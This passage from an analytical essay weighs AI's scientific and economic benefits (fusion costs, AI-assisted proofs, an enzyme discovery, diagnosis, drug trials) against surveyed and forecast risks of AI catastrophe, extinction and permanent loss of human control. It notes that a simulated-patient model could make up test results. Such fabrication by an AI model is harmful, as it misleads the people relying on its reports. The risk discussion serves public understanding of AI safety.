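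The gains come late because a new industry starts small. Fusion supplies 2 terawatt-hours in 2035 and only 375 in 2050. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Renewable generation should grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours every year to 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. At that rate, renewables add as much annual generation in four and a half months as fusion would supply in 2050, after 15 years on the market.

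The results also depend on assumptions about substitutes. Armstrong and colleagues kept fission nearly flat in the United States and Europe because they expected public opposition, regulation and delays to hold it back. If those obstacles eased, fission would take some of fusion's market. They also assumed that solar and wind would cost more as their share of generation grew, because large amounts of variable power are hard to absorb. In a separate model of New England, the price at which fusion becomes worth building is at least $4,000 per kilowatt lower if gas plants that capture 95% of their carbon are available. Fusion is worth most where renewable resources are poor, such as in the south-eastern United States. The windy centre of the country needs it only under a very strict emissions limit.

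### How far costs could fall

The MIT study assumes that fusion plants get much cheaper over the century, and recent work suggests they may not do so that quickly. Engineers measure this with the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number of plants doubles. If the first plant costs C₁ and the learning rate is x, the n-th plant costs:

Cₙ = C₁ × (1 − x)ᵈ,  where n = 2ᵈ

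Earlier projections for fusion assumed learning rates of 8 to 20%. Researchers at ETH Zurich compared fusion with technologies that share its main characteristics and estimated 2 to 8%. Fusion plants are large and extremely complex, and builders will have to adapt them to each site, all of which tends to slow learning. Lingxi Tang, who led the work, says in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* that it gives the first evidence-backed range for fusion. In *Nuclear energy*, Tang, Noll and colleagues conclude that governments should not fund fusion as a core part of future energy systems unless developers come up with different kinds of designs.

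These learning rates imply very different numbers of plants. If learning alone had to deliver the MIT study's fall in cost from $11,000 to $4,300 per kilowatt, the industry would need to build about 19 plants at a learning rate of 20%, about 2,500 at 8%, and more than 300,000 at 5%. The main MIT case has roughly 3,400 gigawatts of fusion in 2100, or 3,400 plants of one gigawatt each. That would be just about enough at 8%, but at 5% the cost would still be near $6,000 per kilowatt. In the MIT model, costs can also fall for reasons other than learning, so this is only a rough test of plausibility.

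Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues reached a similar view in *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), which pooled 56 earlier sources on fusion costs. On average, those sources imply that mature plants would produce electricity at $110 to $144 per megawatt-hour, depending on the type of fusion. Reaching those costs would require learning rates above 30%. Fission's learning rates have been 2 to 15%, and in some countries its costs have risen with experience. For the first commercial fusion plants, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) cites industry and investor estimates of $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour, with $60 to $100 plausible only after many plants have been built.

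Advanced AI could probably add most to fusion's value by helping to design a smaller, simpler machine that factories could make in large numbers. Much of the ETH Zurich team's argument would not apply to such a machine, because the argument concerns the designs that now dominate. Getting those designs to market a few years sooner would add much less.

### Fifteen years earlier

The figures so far compare a world with fusion to a world that never gets it. If fusion would arrive without advanced AI, the gain from AI is only the extra years of having fusion.

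*Is Fusion Too Late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) models Europe's energy system from 2030 to 2100, with fusion arriving in either 2035 or 2050 and costing about $4,000, $5,900 or $8,400 per kilowatt. If fusion arrives in 2035 at the middle price, it saves €253 billion in present value. At the lowest price it saves almost €2 trillion, and at the highest hardly any is built. Spitzer also works for Marvel Fusion, a fusion company, so the team has no obvious reason to understate fusion's value.

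If fusion starts in 2050, the net benefit disappears except in the most optimistic cost cases. At the lowest price and a 2% discount rate, the saving falls from almost €2 trillion to between €500 billion and €600 billion. The team's later summary for MIT Climate, *Is Fusion Too Late?* (2026), puts the loss from delay at more than half. Fusion's long-run share of electricity falls much less. With the cheapest plants, Europe still has a great deal of fusion in 2100, but it spends more before then.

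Some of that loss comes from how the model works. The model ends in 2100, so a late start removes 15 years of savings. The team also assumed that fusion gets cheaper only after it goes on sale, so a plant in 2050 costs as much as one in 2035 would have. Engineers would probably use some of those 15 years to improve the technology.

A rough calculation gives a figure for the whole world. Suppose a delay of d years just moves all the benefits in the MIT study back by d years. At a discount rate of r, the fraction of the present value that people lose is:

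1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵈ

At a 6% discount rate, a 15-year delay reduces the value of fusion by 58% and a five-year delay reduces it by 25%. The table shows these losses as gains from having fusion earlier. Its percentages are shares of all world consumption up to 2100, discounted in the same way, assuming world output starts at $110 trillion in 2024 and grows by 2% a year.

| Gain | $8,000 plants | $5,600 plants |
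|---|---|---|
| Having fusion at all | $3.6 trillion (0.13%) | $8.7 trillion (0.31%) |
| Having it 15 years earlier | $2.1 trillion (0.08%) | $5.1 trillion (0.18%) |
| Having it five years earlier | $0.9 trillion (0.03%) | $2.2 trillion (0.08%) |

The shares are smaller than the 0.4% and 0.9% above because discounting gives little weight to the late decades, when fusion matters most. Getting $8,000 plants 15 years earlier is worth about as much as a one-time gift of one week's world output, and getting them five years earlier is worth about three days' output. A lower discount rate would raise the total value of fusion but reduce the share lost to a delay. At 2%, a 15-year delay loses 26%. Advanced AI gets full credit only if it saves those years, which the experimental record leaves uncertain, and only if fusion works commercially. Spitzer and colleagues compared investment in fusion with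 its potential savings and inferred that investors put the chance of commercial success by 2035 below 20% in most cases.

AI might also make earlier fusion less valuable. In the European model, fusion electricity costs more to generate than the renewable electricity it replaces, and the savings come mainly from needing far less storage. An AI that could redesign a fusion plant could presumably design a better battery too. If it did, fusion would save less by the time it arrived. Even without AI, the grid will probably have changed a great deal before government programmes demonstrate fusion power, as *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021) points out.

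Judging how much risk a gain of this size could justify requires economic models, because the answer also depends on how much people value the extra consumption.

### The climate bet

Fusion is also part of a broader climate argument for building AI quickly. At an event in October 2024, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He granted that AI's electricity use would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. Business Insider reports that he also ruled out meeting the goals through conservation.

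The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI, and asked whether the technology is valuable enough to justify the bet (*Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*). Elsayed-Ali (2025) noted that Google and Microsoft often advertise AI as a tool for sustainability, though their emissions have risen by 48% and 29% respectively.

Those increases are large for the companies but small relative to world totals. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and will use 950 in 2030, or about 3%. Electricity use at AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025. The agency expects emissions from all data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of all emissions from electricity. On these figures, AI's electricity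 use is a local problem for grids and prices but adds only modestly to global emissions, so it is a weak reason to stop building AI.

The agency's figures also partly support Schmidt. Well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories and grids more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies and governments remove the barriers to them. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, and nearly four times what data centres would use in 2030. But faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% over the same period, which might cancel the saving. These uses are also mostly jobs for narrow AI, so they do little to justify the risks of advanced AI.

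Schmidt's bet could succeed through fusion only if the plants arrived in time. In the main MIT case, they generate 375 terawatt-hours in 2050. If all of that replaced coal power, which emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would avoid about 375 million tonnes a year, close to what data centres may emit annually by 2035. Fusion could avoid far more emissions later in the century, but most of the deadlines governments have set would have passed by then.

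Still, the models may understate the climate benefit. In them, the world meets its emissions target with or without fusion, so fusion can only make the target cheaper to meet. If Schmidt is right that the world will miss it, a cheap, clean source of power could prevent some warming, which would be worth more than the savings in the tables. But his explanation for the failure makes this harder to believe. He thinks the world is too disorganised to build the solar farms, power lines and reactors it already knows how to build, and building thousands of fusion plants would take organisation too.

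### Uses of energy that the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues counted only electricity. They also expect fusion to be useful for making hydrogen and low-carbon fuels, heating industrial processes and removing carbon dioxide from the air, but left those uses for another study. *Fusion for high-value heat production* (2025) argues that heat is an unusual opportunity for fusion because the move to low-carbon energy creates demand for it. When Spitzer and colleagues let fusion plants in their model sell heat to nearby towns, the amount of fusion worth building in the cheapest case roughly doubled, to more than 1,400 gigawatts.

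Some omissions make fusion look better than it would be. For instance, Schwartz and colleagues ignored maintenance shutdowns, but a fusion plant may need long ones to replace damaged parts.

More fundamentally, the models can only include demand that somebody has thought of. The European study holds energy demand constant after 2050. Nobody planning the first electric grids could have included data centres. Very cheap energy might similarly make it practical to desalinate water for whole deserts or grow food indoors on a huge scale. People who expect advanced AI to transform the economy can fairly object that a gain of 0.4% reflects today's uses of energy.

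That objection holds only if fusion is much cheaper than any of these studies assume. Electricity at $110 per megawatt-hour, or even $60, is not cheap enough to create industries that can't exist now. If AI found a way to make energy almost free, the saving at present levels of use would be at most about what the world now spends on energy, which is very roughly 5 to 10% of its output. That upper limit is well over ten times the gain in the main MIT case. Any further gain would have to come from new uses of energy, and nobody has a good way to estimate those.

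## The record in mathematics, biology and medicine

In fusion, AI has sped up calculation much more than construction. Other sciences are a useful comparison because they depend on physical work to different degrees. Mathematicians need no laboratory, biologists have to test whether a molecule does what its DNA suggests, and drug developers have to wait years to see what happens to patients. AI's results so far get less conclusive in roughly that order.

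### Two proofs in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all other complex numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from zeros at the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This is also a statement about prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the usual estimate of it, the hypothesis is true exactly when some constant C satisfies, for every x from 2 upward:

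|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

Up to a million, for instance, there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language that mathematicians also used for Grad's conjecture. The community of Lean users certified it a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages, and two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

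Alpöge supplied the starting idea. In his account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogy before Claude overtook him. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function that vanishes many times at each solution he wanted to count. The total number of times such a function can vanish is limited, which limits the number of solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one symmetric setting to another. Claude proposed the length of the chain.

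It is unclear how many years AI saved. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But Alessandro Masullo had been working on a proof without AI for almost 12 years and planned another year of work, as Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports. His 940-page draft came out hours after Alpöge's announcement. Masullo's former supervisor called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Within hours, though, several people had used AI models to find problems in it, and page 522 still has a note for Masullo to state and prove the main theorems. AI may have brought the result forward by only a year or two if his approach works, or by decades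 if it doesn't.

AI did even more of the work on the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic settled on 2 December. The problem concerns linear operators, which turn vectors into other vectors while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (two or more), every operator has an invariant line, because it always rescales some nonzero vector. With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such vector. The shift operator, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), doesn't rescale any nonzero vector, but it still has an invariant subspace, the set of all sequences that begin with zero.

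Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that quantum mechanics uses, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method, which joins larger and larger finite blocks, using operators that reduce every vector to zero when applied enough times, and adds small disturbances so that the blocks approach a single operator on the infinite space. Anthropic credits an internal model with the argument and says that its researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer proof separately, and it passed three different checkers. In 2023, Per Enflo, an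 expert on the problem, had posted a long argument for the opposite answer, which other mathematicians had not managed to confirm.

These extraordinary results are not isolated. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). But the results have few practical uses yet. Mathematicians already assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the main benefit would come from new methods, but nobody has written a readable account of the proof. Alpöge says his code is "full of garbage", though it compiles (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*).

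### An enzyme system with no known job

Researchers discovered CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, after noticing an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2026 Anthropic set up a biology group to look for similar systems. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the group asked Claude to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent, a copy of the model working on its own, planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents went through about 200,000 groups of these enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

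One report described a side discovery by an agent looking at raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. The agent noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, and checked the literature for anything similar. Beside the enzyme's gene are a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, but none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it works on those RNAs, or what the system does for the virus.

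Days after the announcement in September, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. His team had worked on it for four years, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, that its biologists could not see those inputs, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

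Whichever explanation is right, the gain from the agents' work looks small, because the Copenhagen team would presumably have published the same system before long. The speed of the search is more impressive. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this sort of analysis, and the agents did it in under a day. A laboratory could repeat the search on many other families of enzymes.

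Other biologists doubt that the search was the slow part. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that biology would eventually need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off experiments a good student does almost by instinct, and that robotics isn't close to this.

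CRISPR's history shows how long that work can take. Researchers reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, turned them into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and treated the first patients in the decisive trials in 2019. Regulators approved a medicine based on the tool in late 2023. If AI had made everything before the trials ten times faster, those roughly 31 years would have shrunk to about three. With five more years for the trials, the medicine would have taken about eight years instead of 36, and trials would have taken up most of that time. That would be a huge gain, but the estimate is probably too generous to AI, since the early decades also included growing bacteria, building cheap DNA sequencers and testing the tool in animals.

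### Diagnosis on paper

The most striking recent result in medicine comes from applying existing knowledge. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that makes a language model act like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge each other. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 preprint that introduced it, Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI being evaluated starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A second model holds the full file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it, and each medical test has a price.

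In the version Science published in October 2026, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of these cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital from emergency departments, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The AI's tests would also have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians', according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

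The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage, because specialists or teams usually handle cases like the journal's, and neither took part. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also points out that the model answering the questions could make up a test result when the file didn't contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13 of them, so some of the answers used for scoring may be wrong. Still, a gap of 33 to 47 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain easily. The study can't show whether patients would do better, because no patients took part. Microsoft plans to test this with a Boston hospital, where the system will make recommendations for consenting patients alongside their ordinary care.

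MAI-DxO also owes most of its accuracy to the general-purpose model it runs on. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5 with a simple prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and that Microsoft's software added about four points and cut testing costs by about $3,000 a case. In the emergency cases, the software made no clear difference. Hospitals could therefore get much of this benefit from existing models, which is a reason to test and use them but doesn't justify the risk of building far more capable ones.

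### Drugs in trials

An AI-designed drug has to pass a longer series of tests. Phase 1 trials mainly check whether a drug is safe enough to give to people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. Which drug has got furthest depends on what counts as AI-designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, met its main goals in phase 3 in 2025. Its designers at Nimbus and Schrödinger relied heavily on computer simulations of how molecules bind and used machine learning as an aid, so many people don't count it.

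Rentosertib is a clearer case, because AI helped to choose both the biological target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine designed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was designed mainly to check safety.

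Insilico says it took 18 months, instead of the usual several years, to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for preclinical testing. More than four years after it reached that point in early 2021, the best published evidence was this small trial. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of August 2026.

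If AI chose better drugs, more of them would succeed, even if each trial took as long as before. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. The numbers are small and the models have improved since, but the pattern makes sense. Chemists can design a molecule to be absorbed well and to avoid known kinds of toxicity. But most drugs fail because they don't help patients, and whether blocking a particular protein will help depends on biology that nobody fully understands.

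### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, is the best-known argument that AI will speed all this up. He predicts that once powerful AI exists, biologists will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The results would include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer, and perhaps a doubled human lifespan.

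Amodei suggests asking how much progress each extra unit of intelligence brings, given everything else that progress requires, and he lists five things that could limit it. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Some data doesn't exist, and cleverer analysis can't make up for that. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and public opposition slow things down, and physical laws can't be broken. Because of these limits, he expects progress to speed up tenfold, rather than a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

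He thinks the other limits loosen over time, because a clever enough researcher finds ways around them. Laboratory tests on cells might replace some animal studies, for example, and new instruments could supply missing data. He also argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive much of the progress in biology. The same small groups often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters a great deal. Many could also have come earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, which scientists knew about for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes.

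The example supports him on discovery. Trials are the harder part of his case. He points out that drugs with large effects go through faster, and that regulators authorised COVID vaccines within about nine months. There is a statistical reason for this. With the usual standards of evidence, the number of patients that a simple trial needs in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here δ is the average effect of the drug and σ is the typical variation between patients. A trial of a drug with twice the average effect needs a quarter as many patients.

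A smaller trial doesn't make a slow disease show its effects sooner. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease or slows ageing, researchers may have to follow people for many years, unless they find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts the outcome. AI might help find such signs, but researchers would still have to confirm that they predict what happens to patients.

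In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei again predicted five to ten years, this time for curing most major diseases. Trials and approval together typically take six to eight years. If they take seven, a drug would have to enter trials by the third year to reach patients by the tenth. So besides many good ideas, the forecast requires either much shorter trials for most major diseases or cures that are already in development. Cures could arrive that quickly for particular cancers or infections, but for most major diseases the evidence so far makes the forecast look too optimistic.

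### Doubts about science as a whole

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as transformative but doubt that it will change the world quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Mathematics is as checkable as any subject. The enzyme search is a partial counterexample, because the agents had to decide what was interesting, but experts still had to choose among the 19 reports and work out what to test.

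The economic figures fit this view so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and owning shares in it. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". But productivity figures aren't a good measure of research, because a proof adds almost nothing to economic output and a drug adds nothing to sales until it is approved. A real acceleration in science could take years to appear in the data.

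Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to have enormous economic effects but think that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis are wrong to expect them mainly from research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research accounts for less of economic growth than people assume. Much of the rest comes from giving workers more and better equipment. Research is also hard to automate completely, because scientists run experiments, operate machines and manage people as well as think. By the time AI could do all of that, it could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total. Erdil and Barnett soon afterwards co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

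Their argument is about economic value, and it is weaker for medicine because national accounts barely count the extra years of life that a cure provides. But it still makes it harder to justify advanced AI by pointing to cures. If curing most diseases requires AI that can also run laboratories, factories and hospitals, then society cannot get the cures without also automating most work, which would be a much larger upheaval.

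### From proofs to patients

AI has done so well in mathematics partly because results are easy to check. A model can try thousands of ideas and use software to discard the ones that fail, and a proof that passes needs no further testing. The same approach should work wherever a simulation or a quick experiment gives a trustworthy answer. Anthropic has reported that Claude can design proteins that bind to chosen targets as well as leading human experts can, or better. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive. Protein designs can still be checked, because a laboratory can measure whether two proteins bind. Nobody has a comparably quick test for whether a drug will slow Alzheimer's disease over ten years, or whether a reactor wall will survive ten years of neutron bombardment.

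The proofs are strong evidence that advanced AI would produce far more good ideas, but weak evidence about how quickly people would benefit from them. If Insilico's 18 months of design were followed by seven years of trials and approval, the whole process would take 8.5 years, and eliminating the design time would save less than a fifth of that. Larger savings would require fewer failures, shorter trials, or robots that make experiments much faster and cheaper. All three are plausible, but the record doesn't yet show any of them on a large scale.

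Improving AI is closer to mathematics than to medicine, since developers can often test a change within hours or days. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Riemann proof, warning that its methods should also work on anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, AI could become dangerous years before most of its cures reached patients. Developers could slow down at that point and lose less than it might seem, because trials of the drugs that AI had already designed could continue.

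## Surveys, forecasts and incidents: how large the risk is

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires and dividing by the number of houses. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because advanced AI doesn't exist yet and extinction can happen only once.

Statisticians do have a rule for events that haven't happened so far, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n trials without the event, the estimated chance of it at the next trial is:

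1 ÷ (n + 2)

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. If each year since ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts, the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance of disaster in the next year after four safe ones. If each of 100 major models counts, the chance for the next model is 1 in 102. If only superintelligence counts, there have been no trials, and the rule gives its default of 1 in 2, which isn't based on any data.

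So people rely on judgement and indirect evidence. Surveys and forecasting tournaments measure what informed people believe. Incidents and safety tests show how existing AI systems behave, which is firmer evidence, but those systems are much weaker than the ones people fear.

People in the industry call their personal estimate of the risk p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The same source lists 10 to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50% for him. Amodei's 10 to 25%, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent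 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

### What AI researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. The respondents were 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The team worded the question about extinction in three ways and put each version to a different random group.

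One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although it should have been lower than the first group's, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The median for a catastrophe within 100 years was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

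Most respondents (68%) thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists also saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The effects of question wording are a reason not to take the exact figures seriously. When the researchers named the year by which they gave such AI a 50% chance, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they gave probabilities for fixed years, the typical time to a 50% chance was 34 years. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another survey, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

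The estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers the team contacted took part, though checks found no sign of a large bias. About one in ten respondents had thought extensively about AI's effects on society, and people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. They may know more, or they may have taken up the subject because they were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was about 50% when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question. That is ten times the researchers' figure, but most of those who answered had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk.

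The survey is also three years old. Its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce a publishable theorem, but AI has since helped to prove new theorems. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when its *FAQ* listed them as coming soon.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed, and that five would still exceed 10% with practical safeguards. The study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane season can cause financial losses that large. The results are therefore less alarming than they look, and they are weak evidence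 about the risk of extinction.

### What forecasters believe

Researchers know AI but may be poor at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, though most are not AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 169 superforecasters and specialists together in a tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons, and were given incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's forecasts much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

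Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-run risk.

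That last finding also limits how much pessimists can support their view of the risk by pointing to their accurate forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But they were largely junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark scores also doesn't show that someone understands how a superintelligence would behave.

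In a separate project, Forecasting Research Institute staff picked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and had them look for the events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

The most useful recent forecasts come from the institute's standing panel. In May and June 2026 its members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results in the last two rows of this table:

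| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

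The panel's event is much broader than extinction, since the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would qualify. But it doesn't cover every existential risk, because it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came about a year later. Together with the Olympiad result, this is a reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

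### Estimates from scenarios and models

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have written detailed scenarios of how events might unfold. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without their intervention. *AI 2040* recommends the delay rather than predicting it.

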